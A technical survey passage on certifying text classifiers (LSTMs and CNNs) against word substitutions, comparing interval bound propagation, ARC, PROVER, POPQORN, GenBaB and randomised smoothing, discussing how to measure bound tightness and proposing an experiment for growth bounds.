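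Huang, Stanforth and colleagues applied IBP to convolutional text classifiers in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019). They reduce the imprecision caused by drawing a box around the synonyms by passing each permitted word through the first linear layer before computing bounds. If a word lies at $(0,0)$, its synonym lies at $(1,1)$ and the layer's weights are $(1,-1)$, both words give 0, whereas the box gives a range from −1 to 1. Their method does not handle recurrent networks.

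### Sharing work between edited sentences

The word-substitution set lets an attacker replace every word at once, but it excludes insertions and deletions. In *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2021) instead let the user define the set with edit rules, such as "delete a stop word" or "replace a word with a synonym", and a maximum number of uses for each. Their verifier, ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification), encloses the final LSTM states of every sentence these rules and limits allow.

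Many of these sentences begin with the same words, so an LSTM passes through the same states while reading them. ARC computes those states once. It also merges the states of different sentences into boxes. If substitution is the only rule, it keeps one box for each number of substitutions used so far. Let $\hat H_{d,j}$ be the box after $j$ words with exactly $d$ substitutions. Then

$$\hat H_{d,j} = \mathrm{LSTM}\big(x_j,\ \hat H_{d,j-1}\big)\ \sqcup\ \mathrm{LSTM}\big(\mathrm{Syn}(x_j),\ \hat H_{d-1,j-1}\big),$$

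where $\sqcup$ means the smallest box that contains both results, and IBP carries each box through the cell. The first term leaves word $j$ alone, and the second replaces it. Deletions and duplications change the length of the sentence, so for those rules ARC also keeps track of how long the edited beginning is.

A 20-word sentence with eight synonyms per word has 12,321 variants with at most two substitutions. Running the LSTM on each variant separately takes 246,420 cell evaluations. ARC needs 96 by the formula above, each on intervals instead of single numbers. It loses some precision because a merged box also contains states that no edited sentence produces.

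For small sets of edits, Zhang and colleagues could measure robust accuracy exactly by running the network on every variant. On SST-2, with up to two deletions of stop words and two substitutions, a normally trained LSTM was robust on 68.9% of the test sentences, but ARC certified only 4.6%. An LSTM trained with ARC's bounds was robust on 77.0%, and ARC certified 72.5%. In the IMDB results of Jia and colleagues, it was unclear whether the low certified accuracy of normally trained networks came from loose bounds or from a weak attack, but here it clearly comes from loose bounds.

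Bouri and Saoud describe ARC as working only for up to two word substitutions. This is wrong. Two is the limit in most of the paper's training runs, but the method accepts any limit, and for a single rule the number of cell evaluations grows only in proportion to it. Zhang and colleagues certify sentences against three substitutions in one test. In another, they take an LSTM trained for two duplications and two substitutions and raise both limits together, up to five of each:

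| Limit on each kind of edit | Certified accuracy | Exact robust accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 49.5% | 61.9% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 45.0% | not computed | 67.9% |
| 5 | 41.7% | not computed | 67.6% |

At the last limit, a single sentence can have about $10^{10}$ variants, and certifying the test set still takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. The method is limited by its precision rather than its running time, since the gap between certified and exact accuracy grows from 3.6 to 12.4 points over the first three rows.

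A smaller set of edits also makes training easier. On IMDB, a bidirectional LSTM trained with ARC for one substitution had a clean accuracy of 87.7% and a certified accuracy of 77.8%. In the same test, an LSTM trained with Jia and colleagues' method for any number of substitutions had a clean accuracy of 76.8% and a certified accuracy of 67.0%. Much of ARC's lead presumably comes from being trained for exactly the edits in the test. With two substitutions, its certified accuracy fell to 71.0%, while that of Jia and colleagues' network fell only to 64.8%.

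### Enclosing an operation between two planes

IBP records the range of each value but not how the values depend on each other. Linear relaxation bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions of its inputs. The verifier then works backwards from the margin, replacing each value with its lower bound where its coefficient is positive and its upper bound where it is negative. When only the network's inputs remain, it sets each one to the end of its range that gives the lowest margin. Opposing effects of the same word can cancel before this last step.

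The hard operations in an LSTM are the products $\sigma(x)\,y$ and $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$. Each is a curved surface over a rectangle of possible $(x,y)$, and the verifier needs one plane below it and one above. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, find the lower plane $Ax + By + C$ in their verifier PROVER as follows:

1. Sample 100 points of the rectangle, and use a linear programme to find the plane that lies below the surface at those points with the smallest total gap.
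2. Find the lowest value of the surface minus the plane over the whole rectangle. It occurs at a corner, at a point on an edge where the slope along the edge is zero, or inside where both partial derivatives are zero. For $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ the last case leads to a fourth-degree equation in $\sigma(x)$.
3. If that lowest value is negative, lower the plane by that amount.

The third step makes the plane sound. The upper plane works the same way.

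Their worked example is a cell with two units, no memory of earlier words and one input $x$ between −1.2 and 1.2. All the pre-activations of unit 1 equal $x$, and those of unit 2 equal $0.5x + 1$. The verifier has to prove that $h_2 > h_1$. For unit 2 it finds

$$h_2 = \sigma(o_2)\tanh(c_2) \ \ge\ 0.04\,o_2 + 0.46\,c_2 + 0.01 .$$

The paper gives the range of $c_2$ as −0.79 to 0.62, but the plane isn't a lower bound over that whole range. At $o_2 = 1.6$ and $c_2 = -0.79$, for instance, it lies well above the surface. The range looks like a misprint, because the example's own weights put $c_2$ between 0.23 and 0.77, where the plane is a valid lower bound.

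The plane with the smallest gap doesn't always help the final margin most. PROVER therefore computes five planes for each bound, one from samples of the whole rectangle and one from samples of each of the four triangles that its diagonals create. All five are sound on the whole rectangle, so any weighted average of them is sound too. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights for each input to raise the lower limit of the margin. The first and last rows below are calculated for comparison.

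| Method | Lower limit of $h_2 - h_1$ |
|---|---|
| IBP | −0.30 |
| One plane per bound | −0.11 |
| Adjusted averages of planes | 0.01 |
| True minimum | 0.10 |

Only the adjusted averages prove the claim, and they do so narrowly.

### POPQORN, PROVER and their relatives

POPQORN (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) was the first well-known verifier to bound the products in an LSTM between planes. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), its certificates cover a ball around the input. POPQORN is slow because it finds the planes with a separate gradient-based search for each operation.

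Ryou and colleagues compared PROVER with POPQORN on MNIST. They cut each image into seven slices, which an LSTM with 32 hidden units read in sequence, and allowed only one slice to change at a time. On ten images, PROVER proved larger perturbations safe than POPQORN did, whichever slice changed. For the first slice, where a change has to pass through the whole LSTM, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image, PROVER 348 seconds, and PROVER with single planes 65 seconds.

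They then let every pixel change by up to 0.01 and counted how many of 100 correctly classified images PROVER could certify:

| Slices | Hidden units | Layers | Certified with one plane | Certified with adjusted averages | Seconds for the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

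The number of units barely affects precision, but lengthening the sequence from four slices to seven lowers the certified share from 91% to 63%. This is a problem for text, where a seven-word sentence is short. Ryou and colleagues also certified spoken-word classifiers and a motion-sensor network with four layers of 256 units, but no text classifier.

Cert-RNN (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) encloses the values in zonotopes instead. A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If $x = 0.5 + 0.1\varepsilon$ and $y = 0.3 + 0.1\varepsilon$, then $x - y$ is exactly 0.2, whereas intervals would give a range of 0 to 0.4. Multiplying two values produces a term in $\varepsilon^2$, which the verifier replaces with a constant and a new unknown that covers the error. Each product in each cell adds such an error, so the bounds still loosen as the text gets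 longer. How Cert-RNN compares with newer verifiers is unclear, because its code could not be obtained for comparison with the branch-and-bound method described below.

CNN-Cert (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2019) passes linear bounds through convolutional networks and was designed for images. It is less useful for a text CNN with a single convolutional layer, where linear bounds help mainly when two filters read the same word and the final layer subtracts one filter's output from the other's. If the outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ both equal the word's embedding, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the margin is $z_1 - z_2 + 0.1$, then the margin is always 0.1. Linear bounds recover this value, while IBP gives a lower limit of −0.1.

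Zhang and colleagues compared POPQORN with ARC on 100 SST-2 sentences with up to three substitutions. POPQORN can only certify balls, so they gave it a ball large enough to contain the synonyms.

| LSTM | ARC | POPQORN | POPQORN crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with ARC's bounds | 67% | 22% | 45% |
| Normal training | 5% | 28% | 1% |

ARC, which propagates intervals, took 0.17 seconds per sentence, while POPQORN, which uses linear relaxation, took 12.7 minutes. On the normally trained LSTM, POPQORN certified over five times as many sentences as ARC, even though the ball it certifies contains far more than the synonyms. Linear relaxation is the better choice for a network that already exists. Intervals work well when the network can still be trained, because they are fast enough to compute at every training step.

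### Splitting the problem into cases

When a first proof attempt fails, a verifier can split the range of one value inside the network, as Lin and Hong do at zero in the example near the beginning. Branch-and-bound keeps splitting the parts that still fail until it has proved all of them or runs out of time.

Zero is the natural place to split a ReLU, which is linear on either side. A product has no such point. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extend the method to products and other smooth operations with a verifier called GenBaB. It builds on linear bounds for products that follow from a simple inequality. If $x \ge \underline{x}$ and $y \ge \underline{y}$, then $(x-\underline{x})(y-\underline{y}) \ge 0$, and so

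$$xy \ \ge\ \underline{y}\,x + \underline{x}\,y - \underline{x}\,\underline{y}.$$

The upper limits of $x$ and $y$ give a second lower plane in the same way, and an adjustable weight mixes the two. The gap below the surface is at most the product of the two ranges' widths. For a forget gate between 0.2 and 0.8 and a cell state between −1 and 1, the gap is at most 1.2. Splitting the cell state's range at zero halves this limit.

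In an LSTM, the cell state feeds both the next forget-gate product and a tanh, so splitting it once tightens the bounds on both operations. GenBaB chooses the splitting points that leave the smallest total gap and stores them in a table in advance. It does this once per network, which takes about 13 minutes for an LSTM. To decide which value to split, it uses linear bounds it has already computed to estimate how each candidate would affect the final margin.

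The LSTM results are for images, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The first network is PROVER's seven-slice LSTM. The test set for the two CIFAR-10 networks contains only hard cases, because the researchers removed images that basic linear bounds could certify and those on which an attack succeeded.

| LSTM | PROVER | Linear bounds without splitting | GenBaB | Most that could be certified |
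|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 slices, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 patches, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 patches, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

Most of the improvement over PROVER on MNIST comes from the adjustable linear bounds, which treat sigmoid, tanh and multiplication as separate operations. Splitting adds only two certified images there, but for a feedforward network with sine activations it raises the number from 4 to 60 out of 100. An LSTM has many products in sequence, and each split tightens only the operations that the chosen value feeds directly. Shi and colleagues do not test a text classifier, so how much splitting helps on a sentence of 20 or 200 words is unknown.

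### Voting over random changes

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier around an existing one, called the base classifier. To classify a text, the new classifier makes many randomly changed copies of it, runs the base classifier on each copy and returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often. This works for any architecture, because it uses only the base classifier's predictions and not the network's internal operations.

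SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) changes words at random to others from lists of similar words. Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability that the base classifier chooses class $c$ on a random version of $x$. If an attacker turns $x$ into $x'$, the random versions of $x'$ are mostly also possible versions of $x$, since synonyms have similar lists. Suppose all lists have the same length, and the original and new word at position $i$ share a fraction $o_i$ of their lists. If the attacker replaces the words in a set $R$, then for every class

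$$|p_c(x') - p_c(x)| \le q, \qquad q = 1 - \prod_{i \in R} o_i .$$

This is because one can draw the two random versions together so that they are identical with probability $1-q$, and the classifier gives identical texts the same answer. The vote therefore can't change if the leading class is ahead of every rival by more than $2q$. With two classes, the leading class needs a probability above $0.5 + q$.

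If every synonym shares 90% of its list with the original word, the requirement grows quickly with the number of substitutions:

| Substitutions | $q$ | Probability needed, with two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 0.52 | impossible |

With an overlap of 99%, certifying against 20 substitutions requires a probability of only 0.68. The certificate thus depends on the lists at least as much as on the network. Longer lists can overlap more, but they also include less similar words, which the base classifier must handle.

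RanMASK (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) hides most of the words at random and runs the base classifier on the rest. The votes can change only if a changed word is visible. If 10 words of a 100-word text are visible and the attacker changes five, at least one of the changed words is visible with probability 0.42, so by the same argument the leading class needs a probability of 0.92. Leaving only five words visible lowers the required probability to 0.73, but gives the classifier less information. This certificate covers any replacement, including antonyms, and needs no synonym list. Text-CRS (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extends smoothing to reordered, inserted and deleted words, with a different kind of random noise for each.

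Nobody can compute $p_c(x)$ exactly, so the certificate rests on a sample of votes. If $n$ random versions give the leading class a share $\hat p$, then Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives

$$p \ \ge\ \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

with confidence $1-\alpha$. Suppose 80% of the votes are for "positive" and $\alpha$ is 1%. With 5,000 votes, the true probability is at least 0.779, which is enough for two substitutions in the table above. With 100 votes, the limit is only 0.648, which is enough for one substitution but not for two. More votes can't remove the risk altogether. For each text there is up to a 1% chance that the limit is too high, and a certificate based on it may be false.

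The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. A single run of the base classifier may still misclassify the text after one substitution, so a system is protected only if it takes the vote for every text it receives, which requires many runs per prediction. Because the certificate concerns the true probabilities on the attacked text, a vote over a finite sample can still pick the wrong class when those probabilities are nearly equal, unless the system declines to answer when the vote is close.

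Zhang and colleagues applied both SAFER and ARC to a bidirectional LSTM trained with ARC on IMDB, using SAFER's synonyms. For up to two substitutions, certified accuracy was 86.7% with SAFER, at a 1% error level, and 79.6% with ARC. ARC's result holds with certainty for the LSTM itself, whereas SAFER's holds only statistically, applies to the smoothed classifier, and requires thousands of runs per review.

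### Where growth bounds stand

For the convolutional classifier, growth bounds can't give a better certificate than IBP if one turns them into caps as described earlier. A cap allows each window's response to rise or fall by the same amount. IBP computes the actual lowest and highest response, which always lie within those limits, and takes about as much computation.

With an LSTM, the answer depends on the size of the change. Take the cell from the beginning of this section, but measure changes from the word at 0. If the word can move by up to 1, the slope bound for the cell state is 0.725. This puts the cell state between −0.22 and 1.22, much looser than IBP's 0.269 to 1.057. If the word can move by only 0.1, the slope bound falls to 0.301:

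| Method | Range of the cell state | Width |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.475 to 0.552 | 0.077 |
| Growth bound | 0.470 to 0.530 | 0.060 |
| True range | 0.500 to 0.527 | 0.027 |

A stronger word lowers the forget gate and raises the new content. The derivative adds these two effects with their signs, so they partly cancel, whereas IBP takes the worst case of each. Growth bounds may therefore be useful for LSTMs when the synonyms lie very close together. It is unknown whether this advantage holds over a whole sentence, because the calculation from word to word uses absolute values and so loses later cancellations. The growth bound papers report faster training than IBP, but no certificates to compare with IBP's.

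The figures in the final table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. PROVER's share counts only images that the network classified correctly, and the text results cover different numbers of substitutions.

| Method | Changes covered | Architectures | Guarantee | Cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth bounds (GBM, S-GBT) | any box, such as one around synonyms | LSTM, CNN; GBM also S4 | certain, once carried through to the margin | one pass of bounds through the text | no certified accuracy |
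| IBP, Jia and colleagues | any number of listed synonyms | LSTM, CNN, averaged word vectors | certain | 5 seconds per 1,000 reviews (CNN) | IMDB: 74.2% (CNN), 63.0% (LSTM) |
| ARC, Zhang and colleagues | limited numbers of chosen edits | LSTM, also bidirectional and tree-shaped | certain | 0.17 seconds per sentence | IMDB, two substitutions: 71.0% |
| POPQORN, tested by Zhang and colleagues | a ball around each word vector | recurrent networks, including LSTM | certain | 12.7 minutes per sentence | SST-2, three substitutions: 22% and 28% |
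| PROVER, Ryou and colleagues | a small change in every input number | LSTM | certain | 32 seconds per image | MNIST, seven slices: 63% |
| GenBaB, Shi and colleagues | a small change in every input number | LSTM and many others | certain | up to 300 seconds per image | the same MNIST network: 84 of 100 |
| SAFER, tested by Zhang and colleagues | listed synonyms | any, as base classifier | statistical, for the smoothed classifier | thousands of runs per review | IMDB, two substitutions: 86.7% |

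## Measuring how tight a bound is

When a verifier certifies few sentences, either the network is fragile or the bound is loose. To tell which, one needs to compare the bound with the size of the smallest change that overturns the same network's prediction on the same sentence.

### The tightness ratio

For one input, let $r^*$ be the distance to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. A verifier gives a lower limit $r_{\text{low}}$ on this distance. One tries a radius, enlarges it if the certificate succeeds, shrinks it if the certificate fails, and so closes in on the largest radius that works. An attack gives an upper limit $r_{\text{high}}$, the distance to the closest class-changing input it can find. Then

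$$r_{\text{low}} \le r^* \le r_{\text{high}},$$

and the tightness ratio $r_{\text{high}}/r_{\text{low}}$ is at least 1. A ratio of 1.1 proves that the certified radius is nearly as large as it could be. A ratio of 20 is harder to interpret, because the bound may be loose or the attack weak.

For example, take a single word with a one-dimensional embedding of 0, and a network whose margin at $v$ is $0.2 - \tanh(2v) + \tanh(v)$. IBP bounds the two tanh terms separately, so its lower bound on the margin for $v$ between $-r$ and $r$ is $0.2 - \tanh(2r) - \tanh(r)$, which stays positive up to $r = 0.067$. If the nearest word that changes the class lies at 0.3, the ratio is $0.3/0.067$, or about 4.5.

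In this example we can also find the true distance, because the margin reaches zero at $v = 0.224$. The ratio is therefore the product $3.35 \times 1.34$. The factor of 3.35 measures the verifier's looseness. The factor of 1.34 arises because no word lies between 0.224 and 0.3, so an attack limited to words cannot get closer than 0.3.

### The maximal safe radius of text classifiers

La Malfa and colleagues measured both limits for text. They call $r^*$ the maximal safe radius, and in their main experiments they varied only one word's vector at a time. They scaled each embedding coordinate to run from 0 to 1, so the diameter of the embedding, the largest possible distance between two words, is $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions.

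They trained more than 20 networks, either three-layer CNNs or LSTMs with 256 units, on four datasets. They cut the texts to at most 100 words for IMDB, 25 for SST, 49 for AG News (four news topics) and 14 for NEWS (seven topics). Some networks used GloVe vectors or a version of GloVe trained on Twitter, and others learned their own embedding during training with the Keras library.

The lower limits came from CNN-Cert for the CNNs and POPQORN for the LSTMs. For the upper limits they used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each node of the tree stands for a set of words to replace, and the search repeats four steps:

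1. Pick a promising node, weighing large drops in the network's confidence against nodes that the search has rarely tried.
2. Add child nodes, each of which replaces one more word.
3. Sample 1,000 replacements at each child from the nearest words in the embedding, and record the largest drop in confidence.
4. Pass the result back up the tree to guide the next choice.

A filter removes replacements with an unsuitable part of speech, but it does not require synonyms. In one review, the search changed the class by replacing "many" with "worst". The distance to such a replacement is a valid upper limit on the radius, since any point that changes the class gives one, but it is little evidence of how robust the classifier is to synonyms.

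The table below combines two sets of results from the paper's appendix, both in Euclidean distance. The last column is a calculation from them.

| Dataset and network | Embedding | Certified radius, all words | Nearest attack, attacked words | Words with a successful attack | Attack distance ÷ certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | Keras, 50 numbers | 0.394 | 0.410 | 1.4% | 1.0 |
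| IMDB, CNN | GloVe, 50 | 0.133 | 0.390 | 5.1% | 2.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | Twitter, 50 | 0.143 | 0.329 | 7.7% | 2.3 |
| SST, CNN | Keras, 50 | 0.029 | 0.444 | 19.9% | 15 |
| SST, CNN | GloVe, 50 | 0.053 | 0.385 | 37.4% | 7.3 |
| SST, CNN | Twitter, 50 | 0.059 | 0.329 | 36.3% | 5.6 |
| NEWS, LSTM | GloVe, 50 | 0.013 | 0.405 | 34.0% | 31 |
| NEWS, LSTM | GloVe, 100 | 0.018 | 0.442 | 29.1% | 25 |
| NEWS, LSTM | Twitter, 50 | 0.009 | 0.314 | 30.6% | 35 |
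| NEWS, LSTM | Twitter, 100 | 0.008 | 0.417 | 27.7% | 52 |

The gap is a factor of 1 to 15 for the CNNs and 25 to 52 for the LSTMs, even though the LSTMs' inputs are at most 14 words long. The datasets and verifiers also differ, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

These quotients are only rough tightness ratios, because the two averages cover different words. In the first row, the search found an attack for only 1.4% of the words, presumably the most fragile ones. Their certified radii are probably below average as well, so the ratio for these words alone would be larger than the seemingly perfect one shown.

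The upper limits in the paper's main results table imply a much larger gap, because the table assigns the full diameter to every word for which the search found no attack. For IMDB with GloVe, the average upper limit is 0.951 of the diameter, of which 0.949 comes from the 94.9% of words without an attack. Dividing this average by the certified radius of 0.018 would give a gap of 53 instead of 2.9, almost entirely because of the assigned value.

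The table omits AG News because the paper labels the lower limits for that dataset as Euclidean in one place and as the largest change in any coordinate in another. The limits still show how the bound shrinks as more words are allowed to change. With 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the certified radius is 0.040 for one word and 0.020, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 for two, three, four and five words. The radius is almost inversely proportional to the number of words, as expected from a bound that adds up every word's worst case.

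La Malfa and colleagues also infer from the lower limits that LSTMs are less robust to changes in early words, because POPQORN certified smaller radii for the first words of a text than for later ones, while the CNNs showed no such trend. But a change to an early word passes through more cells, and POPQORN's approximation error grows with each cell, which could also explain the smaller radii. The lower limits alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but attack distances for each word position would, because they don't depend on the verifier's precision.

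Comparisons across embedding sizes need similar care. On SST with Keras embeddings, the certified radius falls from 0.278 of the diameter with 5 numbers per word to 0.002 with 100, a factor of about 140. In unscaled distance it falls from 0.623 to 0.023, a factor of 27. Most of the gap between these two factors comes from dividing by a diameter that grows with $\sqrt d$.

### Separating the sources of looseness

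A single ratio doesn't show which part of a calculation to improve. For a sensitivity bound with a fixed list of synonyms, one can find this by starting from the largest change that any listed word actually causes and adding one approximation at a time. Each approximation multiplies the bound by some factor, and the product of these factors is the total overestimate.

The following example shows five such steps. A word has the embedding $(p, q) = (0, 0)$, and its only synonym is at $(0.2, 0.2)$. The network computes $h_1 = 2p$ and $h_2 = p + 0.5q$, and its margin is $\tanh(1 + h_1 - h_2)$.

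| Calculation | Largest change in the margin | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| The listed synonym only | 0.039 | |
| Every point in the box around both words | 0.072 | 1.9 |
| Smallest valid growth bound matrix on that box | 0.146 | 2.0 |
| The same, with slopes from interval arithmetic | 0.190 | 1.3 |
| The same, with absolute values taken in each layer | 0.444 | 2.3 |
| One matrix for the whole vocabulary | 0.700 | 1.6 |

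The final bound is 18 times too large, although no single step loosens it by more than a factor of 2.3. These factors depend on the order of the steps, so networks can be compared only if the order is the same for all of them.

The corner of the box at $(0.2, 0)$ gives the largest change, but no word lies there. For a real network, one can run every version of a sentence with one or two substitutions and compare the largest change with the largest change found by a gradient search over the box.

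Even a perfect growth bound matrix loses tightness because it applies the steepest slope along the whole path and does not account for $p$ and $q$ moving the margin in opposite directions. One can measure this loss by computing derivatives at many points in the box and keeping the largest absolute value of each entry.

**Shared inputs.** Interval arithmetic lets $h_1$ and $h_2$ vary independently, although both depend on $p$. It therefore bounds the tanh input between 0.7 and 1.4, when the true range is 0.9 to 1.2. Comparing the calculated matrix with the sampled one measures how much this loosens the bound, as it did for the one-number LSTM cell, where the factor was 2.4.

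*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures this loss precisely for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. If $W^{(1)}, \dots, W^{(L)}$ are the layers' weight matrices, the best possible box comes from $|W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)}|$, while IBP uses $|W^{(L)}| \cdots |W^{(1)}|$. The tightness is the first matrix divided entrywise by the second, and it is 1 if no cancellation occurs. In the example, the two products are $(1,\ 0.5)$ and $(3,\ 0.5)$, so the tightness is one third for $p$ and 1 for $q$.

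A matrix whose domain is the whole vocabulary must allow for the steepest part of the tanh, where the slope is 1. Near this word, the interval calculation gives a slope of at most 0.635. Computing the matrix on both domains gives the factor by which the larger domain loosens the bound.

Sampling and gradient searches can miss the true maximum, so the intermediate factors are estimates. If a search returns too small a number for one row, the next factor is too large by the same proportion, and the total doesn't change as long as the first row is exact.

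An LSTM's bound can be looser than a test of one cell shows, because every later cell multiplies the earlier overestimate. One can measure this added looseness by replacing a word, recording the largest real change in the hidden state at each later position, and dividing the calculated bound by that change. If this ratio starts at 2.4 and grows by 10% per word, it reaches 16 after 20 words. The same measurement would show how much of POPQORN's trend over word positions comes from the verifier. In a CNN, summing over all the words when only one window counts can loosen the bound far more, as in the earlier 256-word example, where it did so by a factor of 85.

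### Why a tighter bound can train a worse network

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that the loosest bound usually worked best for training image classifiers, although the tightest seems the natural choice. They measured each bound's tightness on a normally trained network, as the area under the curve of the certified share of images against perturbation size. They then trained a new network with each bound and certified it with the same bound. The results below are for a convolutional network on MNIST, where each pixel may change by up to 0.3.

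| Bound | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified after training with it |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

IBP was best in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. The exception was a fully connected network on pictures of clothing, where CROWN-IBP (R) reached 41.1% and IBP reached 40.4%.

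Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to how gradient descent searches for weights. It changes them in small steps and relies on the loss changing smoothly, and two properties of the tighter bounds interfere with this.

The first problem is that the bound can be discontinuous in the network's weights. Suppose a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, where $w$ is a weight between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is always 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by one of two straight lines, depending on whether the ReLU's input range extends further below or above zero. For $w \le 0$ it gives the correct lower limit of 1, but for $w$ just above zero the limit drops to almost 0. The gradient is zero to the left of the jump, so the training algorithm can't detect the drop from it.

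The other property is sensitivity to small weight changes. When the first layer's weights shift along a line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in the shift. CROWN and DeepZ divide by weight-dependent quantities at every layer, so their bounds are ratios of polynomials. According to the paper's formula, the degree of these polynomials can reach 60,000 in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Bounds of this form can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

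Tightness still matters when these other properties stay the same. The researchers loosened IBP by widening the interval before each ReLU by a fixed amount on both sides. The certified share was 85.4% with a widening of 0.01, 80.0% with 1, and 13.4% with 5. They also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but removing a discontinuity typically made a bound looser or introduced a new problem. None of the repaired versions beat IBP.

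Training with a mix of CROWN-IBP (R) and plain IBP has been more successful, often outperforming IBP alone. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that the leading methods train with deliberately unsound versions of IBP's bounds, which constrain the network less. This is legitimate as long as a sound verifier produces the final certificates. The paper proposes smoothing the loss so that training can benefit from tight bounds.

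None of these experiments used text or recurrent networks, but they are relevant to growth bounds because a loose penalty on $M$ may still work well for training. Unlike a certificate, the test results under attack don't depend on $M$ being tight.

### What theory says about the limits

Jovanović and colleagues prove that the paradox could not occur with a perfect training algorithm if one bound is provably tighter than the other on every network. On the network with the highest certified share under the looser bound, the tighter bound certifies at least the same inputs, so the highest share achievable under the tighter bound is no lower. hBox is provably tighter than IBP in this sense but still gave a worse result, so the training must be the cause.

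A verifier that relaxes one neuron at a time cannot always find a tight bound for an already trained network, whichever planes it chooses. Suppose $x$ and $y$ lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes their maximum as $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. The largest possible output is 1. IBP gives an upper bound of 2 because it adds the largest $y$ to the largest ReLU output. The smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph between −1 and 1 is a triangle with upper edge $(u+1)/2$, which gives a bound of 1.5. A tighter bound requires considering several quantities together or splitting into cases. Splitting at $x = y$ gives exactly 1, because the expression equals $x$ in one case and $y$ in the other.

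In principle, even interval bounds are enough if training can choose any network. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Baader and others that networks certified with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Like the GroupSort theorems, it doesn't show how to find the weights.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* partly explains why IBP training finds networks with usable bounds. It proves that, for deep linear networks and under conditions on how the two matrix products respond to the weights, a small gradient step that reduces the extra loss due to the box does not reduce tightness. Training adapts the network to the bound, which is consistent with the small gaps between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack in Jia and colleagues' trained text classifiers.

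### An experiment for growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud conclude that the GBM gives "tight bounds", but they never compare $M$ with actual derivatives or a cap with an actual change in output. The sum of $M$ falls under their penalty, which could mean that the network has become less sensitive or that the bound has become tighter. Bouri and colleagues don't report the tightness of $T$ either. Without certified accuracies, nobody knows whether the bounds can certify a useful share of real sentences.

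One experiment could supply all of these measurements.

1. **Train the networks.** Train a BiLSTM and a CNN in four ways: normally, with the GBM penalty, with both the GBM and S-GBT penalties, and with IBP. Use the same frozen GloVe vectors throughout and tanh in every CNN. Repeat each training from several random starting points and with several penalty weights, because a single setting may favour one method. How to compare such methods fairly is itself a current research question, which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) takes up.
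2. **Fix the substitutions.** Use the 8 nearest GloVe words within a distance of 0.5, as both papers say they do, and restrict every attack to this list.
3. **Fix the test texts.** Draw 1,000 texts from each dataset before running any network, and count misclassified texts as failures. Include SST as well as IMDB and Yahoo, because bounds that fail on long reviews may still work on short sentences.
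4. **Run four verifiers on every network.** These are the composed growth bound, the local second-order bound, IBP and a linear-relaxation verifier that handles LSTM products. For the CNN, the first two should use one window at a time. For the BiLSTM, both must carry their bounds through every cell, and the second-order one needs the derivative terms that the printed formulas omit.
5. **Find the exact answer where possible.** Allow at most one substitution in long reviews, which gives a 512-word review 4,097 variants, and at most two in short sentences. Running all the variants gives the exact robust accuracy for these smaller sets, on which the verifiers should also run.
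6. **Measure tightness.** Scale each text's box around the original vectors by a factor $\lambda$. Record the largest $\lambda$ that each verifier certifies and the smallest at which a gradient search finds a change of class, and report the median ratio. If the search finds nothing, record that the upper limit is unknown instead of assigning a value.

With the penalty weights fixed, steps 1 and 4 produce a grid of 16 certified accuracies for each architecture and dataset. Comparing the four networks under one verifier shows whether a penalty makes a network easier to certify, and comparing the four verifiers on one network shows which bound is tightest. The grid would therefore test both possible meanings of a claim that S-GBT improves certified robustness.

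Some results are known in advance and can be used to check the code. An attack cannot succeed on a text that a verifier has certified for the same substitutions, and a sampled derivative cannot exceed its entry in $M$. On the CNN, IBP must certify every text that the composed growth bound certifies on the same box.

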